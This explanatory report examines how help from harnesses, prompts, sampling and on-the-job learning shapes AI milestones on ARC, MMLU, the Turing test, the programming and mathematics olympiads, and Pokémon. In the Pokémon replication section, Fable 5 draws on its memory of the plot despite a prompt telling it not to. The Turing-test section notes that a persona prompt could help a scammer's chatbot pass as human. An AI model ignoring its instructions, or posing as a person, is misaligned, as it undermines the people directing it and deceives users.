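Since testing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize has had a policy of reporting standard and adapter results separately, with each labeled. ARC Prize leaves code tools and web search off by default and promises to declare any tools it enables. Customers can look at the adapter score, and researchers comparing providers can use the standard one.

The policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, and the published cost of every Astra run exceeded it. A model held to the limit might have had less opportunity to think or to finish its games. ARC Prize also hasn't applied the labelling to its *Results* page, which gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% appear in the same column without any mention of the harness.

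## Which other milestones depended on the help allowed?

As with ARC-AGI-3, several well-known claims that AI had caught up with people depended on help that a stricter tester would have ruled out. In most cases, a later model did as well or better with less help.

### Gemini Ultra's exam score

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including law, biology and history. Its creators estimated human-expert accuracy at 89.8%. In December 2023, *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04%, making it the first model to reach the human-expert level.

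To get that score, Gemini Ultra wrote out 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer counted; otherwise, the model gave its most likely answer without written reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to choose how much agreement to require from each model. It also tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
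| Five demonstrations, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Vote among 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Vote among 32 chains, with the fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra scored six points below the experts and also trailed GPT-4 when it was given five demonstrations and allowed one answer per question. With the full method, it scored a quarter of a point above the experts and nearly three points above GPT-4. Most of its gain came from the fallback rule, which did not raise GPT-4's score.

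Google published the lower score beside the higher one, so readers could see how much the method mattered. The comparison with people is weaker because the expert figure is an estimate, the higher score exceeds it only slightly, and an expert taking an exam can't choose among 32 drafts.

Google was more careful with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A hundred extra steps of fine-tuning on web text that matched the benchmark's training set raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google reported this as a warning about the benchmark and gave 87.8% as the model's official result.

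Part of the help on MMLU has since been built into the models. Reasoning models such as o1 write out their reasoning even if the tester doesn't ask for it. A tester can still add voting among many answers.

### The persona that passed the Turing test

In the standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with undergraduates and online workers. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games.

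For those games, GPT-4.5 was prompted to play a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. Its instructions were to use some slang, leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not try very hard to seem human. Without this persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, was picked 56% of the time with the persona and 38% without it.

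The plain prompt already contained a lot of help, including the rules of the game, recent news and facts that the participants would know, so the doubling measures the effect of the persona alone. The audience also had a large effect. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its games against online workers, which wasn't significantly worse than chance, but only 28% against undergraduates.

Jones and Bergen picked this persona from five prompts in an earlier trial with visitors to their website. They then tested it on new people, so the 73% doesn't merely reflect choosing the prompt that happened to score highest. The human players got only short instructions, but they didn't have to pretend to be something they weren't.

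If GPT-4.5 passes only with a persona, some of the credit might seem to belong to whoever wrote the persona, but Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference". They point out that people also wrote the rules for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that won 23% of its games, and that a developer could train a model to behave as the persona prompt tells it to. They add that being easy to change with a prompt is arguably part of what makes a model capable of passing as human.

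The results mostly support them. The prompt gave advice about style but couldn't supply answers to whatever an interrogator might ask. It also raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18, whereas a prompt that was solely responsible for the performance would probably have helped both about equally. Still, the score without the persona measures whether a model can work out for itself how to seem human, and neither model could do that against undergraduates.

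### From o1-ioi to o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024, contestants had ten hours for six problems worth 600 points in total, and they could submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy that OpenAI's engineers built around it:

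1. Split each problem into its scored subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Have the model write test inputs, then group together programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and penalties for failed tests. The engineers tuned the weights on problems from earlier contests.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask, and use the results to rule out others.

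A gold medal took about 360 points.

| System | How it chose what to submit | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection strategy | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | The 50 programs that took the most computing, out of 1,024 | 50 | 396 |

The hand-built strategy added 57 points, which put o1-ioi in the middle of the human field. Raising the submission limit to 10,000, which no student gets, added far more and took o1-ioi just past the gold threshold. It got there only because the contest's own grader then picked out the correct programs, so the result shows that o1-ioi could write gold-level programs, but not that it could recognize them.

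OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next model, o3, whose training data ended before the contest. o3 won gold within the 50-submission limit, without the subtask prompts or the grouping and ranking. It had learned in training to check its own work. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs.

On Codeforces, a site that rates competitive programmers, the hand-built strategy raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without it.

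This is the clearest case of a general model replacing hand-built help, but o3 still had some. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and chose among them with a simple rule, whereas a student writes and improves a few programs. OpenAI had also given o3 even more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so extra training replaced much of the engineering.

### Mathematical olympiads in 2025 and 2026

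The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had scored 35, enough for a gold medal. Dawn reported that about 10% of the human contestants won gold and five had perfect scores.

Google prepared its model more specifically for the IMO than OpenAI did. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes a statement that the result came through general advances in reinforcement learning, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips on IMO problems, according to a passage in its announcement that the software developer Simon Willison highlighted.

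Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that the best of them scored a little under 40%. An experimental model's gold medal was therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with AI that summer.

Terence Tao, a mathematician and former IMO gold medallist, warned against treating an AI system's ability as a single quantity, because results can vary enormously with the resources and assistance it gets. He gave the example of the IMO's student contestants, who normally work alone for four and a half hours a day with pen and paper. If their team leader gave them several days, let them work together and submitted only their best solution, a team that would normally miss bronze might win gold, even though the students would still have written every word.

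That scenario is close to how some AI systems work. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that models often write several solutions and pick the strongest, which is like letting several students pool their answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score but said the organization couldn't validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used. One of that year's graders argued in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an outside arbiter should set and publish the conditions.

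The choice of problems also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a more even spread of difficulty, the same models might have won gold by a smaller margin or missed it.

In 2026, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, got perfect scores, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the companies received the problems after the students had finished, had to answer within a time limit and sent their solutions to the organizers for grading. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help. These conditions address some of the complaints from 2025, but the reported conditions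 don't limit computing or how many solutions a system could write before choosing one.

Unofficial tests of other models suggest that conditions still mattered. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and all four scored 42. Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant, reported a best score of 35 for Kimi K3 in *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*. Different prompts, settings or graders could explain the gap. Cline also reported a score of 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a median of 16 for human contestants.

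Progress since 2024 has clearly been fast. That year, Google's systems took two to three days to solve four of the six problems, and one of them, AlphaProof, was still training during the contest. But it's hard to say how much better the 2026 systems are than the 2025 ones. The grader points out that yearly changes in the exam's content and difficulty make an exact comparison practically impossible.

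### Pokémon with fewer and fewer helpers

Pokémon became an informal test of AI in 2025, when Anthropic's David Hershey streamed Claude playing *Pokémon Red*. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey says he wanted to give the model as little help as possible. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still needed a screen overlay to make sense of the pixel art.

A Gemini model finished first, in May 2025, but with more help. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* compares the harnesses and describes how they changed:

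| Player and game | Finished | Help with seeing and navigating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | May 2025 | A small map, data on where the player could walk, and helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles |
| Gemini, *Blue* | About March 2026 | None of the above, but the model could write its own route-finding code |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | May 2026 | Highlighted walkable squares, a zoom tool and saved screenshots |
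| Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | By June 2026 | None |

Claude's harness lost some features and gained others. It first lost a second copy of Claude that criticized the player's decisions, along with some visual hints and general advice. Hershey later added the zoom tool and the saved screenshots before Opus 4.7's run. Opus 4.7 could also enter longer sequences of buttons in one step, so its step count can't be compared fairly with those of earlier models.

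A small difference in ability decided whether Claude finished. Opus 4.6 reached the last major cave quickly, then spent months stuck there because it didn't recognize the floor switches it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 could see them even without the zoom tool. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* therefore attributes the win to many small improvements rather than a big leap from one model to the next.

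Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 completed *FireRed*, a remake of *Red*, using only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools. Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of attempts or the cost.

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent attempt to reproduce the start of that run. The blogger's harness showed Fable 5 only the screen and its own notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. Fable 5 won the game's first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. The blogger stopped the run at 2,000 turns, so it didn't test the harder parts of the game.

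Fable 5 also had help that no harness had supplied, because it already knew the plot. Early in the game, a character hands the player a parcel. According to the logs, Fable 5 wrote down which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before it received the parcel, even though the prompt had told it not to rely on its memory of Pokémon. A child playing for the first time has to discover the plot, so the fairer human comparison is someone who knows the story but has never played the game.

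### How hand-built help moves into the model

In these cases, a later general model often did not need the help that engineers had once built by hand. In terms of the score S(m, a, t), the model m could now do part of what the adaptation a had done. Through reinforcement learning, o3 learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed for o1-ioi. In Pokémon, the models' vision seems to have improved enough to make the overlay and maps unnecessary, though not necessarily through training on the game.

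A model that needs no visible help may still have had a lot of training for the task, so its score is good evidence of what it can do now, but not of how easily it learned to do it.

In October 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reported the first IOI gold-medal result for a model whose parameters anyone can download. The model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote large numbers of programs. The researchers' software then grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had found that o3 did not need a very similar strategy. So even if one leading model no longer needs this help, the models that most people can run themselves may still need it.

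Some kinds of help also seem less likely to disappear. A long job can outgrow a model's context window, and Fable 5 still relied on notes and summaries in the Pokémon replication. Models may still need to be given the Turing-test persona, because few customers would want a chatbot that acts like a bored teenager by default, even though a developer could train one.

We can't estimate from these examples how often absorption happens, because they are famous partly for how quickly AI improved. Cases where AI continued to need help for years would have attracted less attention.

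### Which date should count?

AI can reach a milestone with help long before it does so without help. Thirteen months passed between Gemini's first Pokémon win and the announcement of Fable 5's. At the IOI, o1-ioi passed the gold threshold in 2024 only with the relaxed submission limit, and OpenAI reported o3's score under the normal limit in February 2025. These gaps are rough because the Pokémon runs used different games and models from different companies.

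Using one date for both events can hide progress or exaggerate it. A chart that recorded only whether AI had finished a Pokémon game would show no change after May 2025, even though later models did much more of the work themselves. A chart that compared an early model without help to a later one with help would exaggerate the progress. Giving both dates and saying what help the system had is more informative.

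There is a good argument that the earlier date matters more. People who use AI rarely care whether the model or the software around it gets the job done. A company can install a harness as soon as one works, rather than wait for a model that doesn't need it. Likewise, a scammer who wants a chatbot to pass as human can copy a persona prompt in seconds, so the 73% is more relevant to this kind of misuse than the 36%.

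The argument depends on whether the help is available outside the test. The persona prompt is easy to add and works in any short conversation. But an agent built for boulder puzzles is useless in most other games, and a large number of attempts, such as o1-ioi's 10,000 submissions, helps only a user who can pick out the correct ones. A programmer with thorough tests could have relied on the assisted result when planning, but one who had to judge each program by reading it would have had to wait for o3.

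## Should a system be allowed to learn on the job before it is judged?

Most of the help described so far came from engineers or testers, but a system can also improve by doing the job and retaining what it learns. Employers expect people to learn this way. A new accountant may not know the firm's software on the first morning, but their employer would be alarmed if they still didn't know it three months later.

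One objection to most comparisons between people and AI is that they test fixed skill. Human competence is largely the ability to learn, so these tests miss much of what makes people useful. The maintainers in METR's study were about 12 times as fast as the contractors, largely because they had already worked with the code. A test that bars learning treats every worker as a permanent newcomer. If a test allows learning, though, the tester has to decide how much to allow and how to count it against the score.

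### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet made a version of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task. A chess program may beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. The full formula also averages over different possible courses of training, but a simplified form is

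intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Skill is the level the system reaches on a task, weighted by how much the task matters. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training material doesn't supply. It is zero if the simplest method that handles the practice cases also handles the test. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system had before it started. Experience is the relevant new information the system takes in, so practising something it already knows adds nothing.

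Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. System A started with 0.1 of the solution and took in 0.2 from experience, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2 on Chollet's measure of intelligence. System B started with 0.5 and took in 0.1, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. An employer would prefer B because it learned the job from half as much experience. But A is twice as intelligent by Chollet's measure, because B already knew most of what it needed.

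Nobody can calculate these terms exactly. Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general procedure can find. Outsiders also don't know what a commercial model learned in training. ARC gets around the problem by using puzzles that need little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects and counting. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) point out in *Continual-ARC* that ARC measures learning only within a single episode and doesn't test whether a system still has a skill when a similar job comes up.

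### Patel's argument about AI workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied a similar idea to jobs in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips from interviews. The models were passable, but they didn't improve with feedback the way a human editor would. Patel thinks people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they work.

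His analogy is a saxophone class in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never held a saxophone. No student learns to play, however good the instructions become.

One reply is that a long context window can hold months of corrections. Patel accepts that models learn within a session, but says the understanding is lost when the session ends or the software condenses it into a summary. Another reply is that the model can write notes. The saxophone analogy is weaker for work that already consists of text, because although a sentence can't teach anyone how to shape their lips, it can record a codebase's naming rule.

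Developers also retrain their models often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of GPT-6 Astra. Retraining improves the model for everybody, but the next version may still not be adapted to one podcaster's taste in clips. A customer can sometimes pay for fine-tuning, but that requires a collection of examples or a way of grading answers for each small part of the job, whereas a human editor needs only a comment.

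A stronger model may also need less on-the-job learning because it gets more of the work right the first time. That would make Patel's argument less important in practice for jobs that depend on general skill, without refuting it. A stronger model helps less when the missing knowledge is specific to the workplace, such as which client always pays late.

### Whole histories and written notes

The simplest way for a system to learn from a job is to keep the full record in its context. It can instead write shorter notes, or use software that extracts facts and retrieves those that seem relevant. None of these methods changes the system's parameters.

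*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods in six kinds of work, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration changes the names and formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

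Each system did every task both with its memory and starting afresh on each question, and the results are averages over five runs per task. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On a scale with a maximum of 1, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%. The table shows average gains for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

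| Memory | Model | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which shortens long histories | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
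| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched it at almost the same cost. Even the best system achieved only a quarter of the available improvement. Systems often kept relying on early, incorrect conclusions after feedback had contradicted them, and in the poker, codebase and medical-study tasks the best one learned very little.

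These results partly support Patel. But the models are several generations old, and the tasks ran for tens of questions rather than months. Domain experts reviewed each task and agreed that it could be learned, but the published ranking contains only AI systems, so it doesn't show how much a person would have improved.

### Notes against new parameters

Lenton and colleagues compared two ways of learning, keeping notes and changing the parameters. They used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles because a program can generate fresh examples of the same hidden rule. Each learner saw 25 rules eight times each, with gaps in between, for 200 puzzles in all. On each puzzle, it could request up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight wrong answers. It lost one point for each demonstration or wrong answer, and all 16 points if it failed the puzzle.

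After the 200 puzzles, each learner was frozen and given two tests, one with new puzzles based on the old rules and one with 100 rules it had never seen. The table shows how much less feedback each learner used than the same system with its memory wiped. Qwen3.5-9B is a small open model, and GLM-5.3 Flash is a stronger one.

| Model | What it kept | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
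| Qwen3.5-9B | Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Every demonstration, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A program for each rule, stored automatically | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Updated parameters | 57% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Notes and programs, with expert guidance on what to save | 74% | 7% |

Only the updated parameters produced a measurable saving on new rules. The stored programs worked very well, but only for the rules they were written for.

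Some of the failures came from the harness. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness displayed only six notes at a time and selected them without information about which puzzle was coming. The relevant note reached the model on just 40 of 154 returns. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, showed no measurable saving with three standard harnesses. When Lenton and colleagues told it to write a program for each rule, check it and reuse it, the saving on old rules rose to 62–72%. The guidance gave a procedure but no answers, so the model seems to have had an unused ability to learn from notes.

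The advantage of updating parameters also needs qualifying. Qwen3.5-9B trained on GLM-5.3 Flash's responses to situations Qwen had got into, and GLM had read the expert guidance, so this was closer to an apprenticeship than to learning alone from its own mistakes. Part of the gain also came from learning to operate the harness, in which the untrained Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 new puzzles, compared with 31 in a simpler setup. The trained version solved 47 to 52, so it had learned something about the puzzles as well.

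### Skill files

A skill file is a set of instructions for a class of tasks, often with scripts, templates or worked examples. The harness makes it available when the model needs it. A hospital might have one for cleaning up a particular kind of scan. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such files on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. Contributors prepared the files from public sources or their own experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a particular task.

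Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. Success rates rose 29 points on natural science tasks but only 12 on software engineering tasks, probably because training data contains much more about software.

Files that the systems wrote for themselves lowered the success rate, by 8 to 12 points with three leading combinations, compared with having no files. Some files contained confident mistakes, and in other cases the system never opened what it had written. But the systems wrote these files before attempting the task. The experiment therefore shows that models can't reliably invent expertise, but it didn't test how well they could write such files after weeks of practice.

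Finding the right file can also be hard. Li and colleagues found that systems usually opened the relevant files, but each task came with its own small folder. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* examined more realistic conditions, including a 2026 experiment in which agents had to search 34,000 files. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose files themselves, even when the useful ones were still available.

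### Training during the test

A system can also update its parameters during the test. On ARC puzzles, it often does this by hiding one of a puzzle's example pairs, training itself to predict that pair from the others, and repeating this with each pair. It makes more exercises by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. After answering, it discards the parameter changes before starting the next puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that systems train at this stage because a puzzle's rule is often missing from the original training data.

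This help seems fair, since the system learns only from examples that a human test-taker also sees. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, used it to reach 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with an image model trained only on ARC data, about the average score of people recruited online. But the system keeps nothing it learns from one puzzle to the next, so such success doesn't answer Patel's complaint about employees who forget.

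Google's AlphaProof did much more training during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and people translated the problems into Lean. When AlphaProof couldn't solve a problem directly, it practised on variants, such as special cases and simpler versions. It tried to prove or disprove each variant, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever led to a valid proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes training on millions of variants.

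AlphaProof solved three problems with this method, including one that only five students solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, and their combined score of 28 points out of 42 was one short of gold. Good students also try simpler versions of a hard problem, but they have an average of 90 minutes per problem. AlphaProof trained for two to three days on each of its three problems, at least 32 times as long.

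### The ARC Prize 2026 winners

The ARC Prize contest limits the time for this kind of learning. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that each entry to the ARC-AGI-2 track runs offline on four graphics processors and has at most 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. In 2025, the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% with a small model that it retrained on every puzzle.

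In December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target, and that Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the best offline entry came within a few points of a leading commercial model, though the two were tested on different hidden sets.

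Retraining on each puzzle doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement since 2025. Nguyen and Trinh's version of the NVARC model, which retrains on every puzzle, averaged 33.06%. They also tried a much larger reasoning model that wrote programs and checked them against the examples, and it reached 56.67%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry whose agents write and test programs, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. These agents still learn during the test, because they can see from a failed program that their idea of the rule is wrong, but they keep what they learn in their working text instead of their parameters.

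Frieder's agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The files survive when its context window fills up. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training its parameters on the test games, which is good evidence that notes can be enough when an agent records the right information.

### When the learning curves cross

Once both sides can learn, the result depends on when the tester measures them. In this invented example, a person and an AI system do the same kind of job repeatedly. Their scores after n jobs follow

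score = ceiling − (ceiling − start) × 2^(−n/h)

where h is the number of jobs it takes to close half the remaining gap to the ceiling. The AI system starts at 60, has a ceiling of 70 and closes half the gap every 5 jobs. The person starts at 30, has a ceiling of 90 and closes half the gap every 20 jobs.

| Jobs already done | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 67.5 | 47.6 |
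| 20 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| 40 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| 80 | 70.0 | 86.3 |

On the first job, the AI system is twice as good as the person. After 32 jobs, the person is slightly better, and after 80 the person leads by 16 points. If the tester wiped the AI system's memory after each job, its score would stay at 60 and the person would catch up after 20 jobs, so letting it learn keeps it ahead for 12 more jobs.

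Besides the crossing, it matters to an employer when the person's total score over all jobs overtakes the AI system's. This happens only after 79 jobs, because the person's early work was much worse. The AI system is therefore the better choice for a contract of 50 jobs, even though the person would be doing better work by the end, while the person is the better choice for a permanent post.

Early scores can be misleading. Over the first ten jobs, the person improves more than twice as much as the AI system, but those scores don't show where either will level off. If the person levelled off at 65, for example, they would never catch up with the AI system.

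### Attempts, hours or money?

The example gives both sides the same number of jobs, but it could instead give them the same amount of time or money. Suppose a person needs 20 attempts to learn a task and an AI system needs 400. Each attempt takes the person two hours and the AI system six minutes, so both need 40 hours. At $50 an hour, the person's training costs $2,000. If each AI attempt costs $1, the AI system's training costs $400. The person therefore needs a twentieth as many attempts as the AI system, but the same amount of time and five times as much money.

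The best unit for measuring practice depends on what is scarce. An AI system can't practise a merger negotiation 400 times if the company does two a year, so attempts are the fairer unit for work like that. Attempts also matter when mistakes hurt someone. Where a program can check the answers and practice is harmless, as in much of mathematics and programming, the number of attempts matters little, and time or cost is more informative.

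Cost puts different methods on one scale, but prices change quickly, so a comparison based on cost needs a date. ARC Prize (2025) reported ARC-AGI-2 scores of 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle and 54% at $30, when the contest winner was scoring 24% at $0.20. Nguyen and Trinh report that by November 2026 an open model could score 42.4% at $0.45.

Lenton and colleagues penalize the use of feedback, which may be closest to what Patel's employer cares about, since a manager's time is often the most expensive part of training. However, they penalize a demonstration and a wrong answer equally, while in a real job a wrong answer might lose a customer and a demonstration might take ten minutes. ARC-AGI-3 penalizes experience by counting actions, but its count ignores how long a system thinks. None of these measures accounts for prior knowledge, which Chollet's formula would also penalize.

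### Copying what one system has learned

When a person learns a job, the next recruit still has to learn it. An AI system's notes, skill files or updated parameters can be copied to a thousand instances of the same model at almost no cost. If the first instance's learning costs $2,000, including the cost of its mistakes, that comes to $2 per instance across the thousand. People pass on skill through manuals and teaching, but much less exactly. Patel also makes this point, and argues that a model that could really learn on the job might quickly become superhuman by pooling what its copies learned across the economy.

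Copying between different models is less reliable. Skill files are ordinary text and scripts, so any compatible system can read them, and the curated files helped every combination that Li and colleagues tried. But in Lenton and colleagues' experiment, more than a hundred notes and files written by GLM-5.3 Flash gave Qwen3.5-9B no measurable benefit unless both models had expert guidance on how to use them. With that guidance, they saved 34% on old rules.

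For an employer, the thousandth copy of a system that has learned a job is as good as the first, and its low cost is an advantage over hiring. But the copy should not be credited with learning the job instantly, because in Chollet's terms the skill is part of its prior knowledge. A fair measure of learning efficiency has to count the experience of every instance that contributed to the skill.

Lenton and colleagues' test of pooled learning shows that whether a system seems to learn faster can depend on the unit of measurement. The system's saving on new rules was 29% when it updated its parameters from one user's puzzles, 40% with two users' puzzles at once, and 39% with four. All three versions worked for 200 rounds, so pooling looks like faster learning when measured by time. But the four-user version had seen 800 puzzles, compared with 200 for the single-user version, so it learned less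 per puzzle.

Pooling also carries risks that a single employee's learning doesn't. A mistaken lesson spreads to every copy, and something learned from one client could reach another, which Lenton and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure. A law firm that must keep clients' affairs separate may be unable to pool anything learned from their files. For that firm, the relevant learning curve is that of an instance working on only one client's files.

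## Does adaptation change how suddenly capabilities appear?

A learning curve tracks one system as it practises. Researchers also plot performance on a task across models, from small to large. Some of these curves stay flat at the level of guessing and then rise steeply, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Where the rise starts and how sharp it looks depend partly on how much adaptation each model gets before the test.

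### Jumps and metrics

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

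Sudden jumps in capability are hard to foresee. The largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with a similar design and three times as many parameters.

Most of these results came from models that saw a few demonstrations and had no further training. In terms of S(m, a, t), Wei and colleagues varied the model and kept the adaptation small. They also warned that better data or training might give smaller models the same abilities. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model already beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size scored close to random guessing.

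In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produces the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and the answer has n digits. If the digits are independent, which is only roughly true, then

chance of a fully correct answer = pⁿ

If four models of increasing size get each digit right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their chances of getting a five-digit answer right are 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. Progress is even on single digits, but on whole answers it seems to start late and then speed up. The smallest model would probably score zero on a test of 100 sums and so look unable to add.

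Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits, and the sudden jumps in performance became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on the original all-or-nothing score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, which give credit only for an exact match or only for picking the right option.

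This explains the arithmetic results well, but not every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored MMLU by the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and still found a sharp turn. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The choice of metric also depends on what the user needs. Someone who needs correct sums can't use an answer with one wrong digit, so the pass-or-fail jump is the one that matters to them.

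### Chance differences between training runs

Charts of emergence usually show one training run for each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this alone can produce a jump in the chart. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random choices made in training between models of the same size. At many sizes, some models learned to add longer numbers than they had practised on, while others failed almost completely. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but there was often no single size at which success began.

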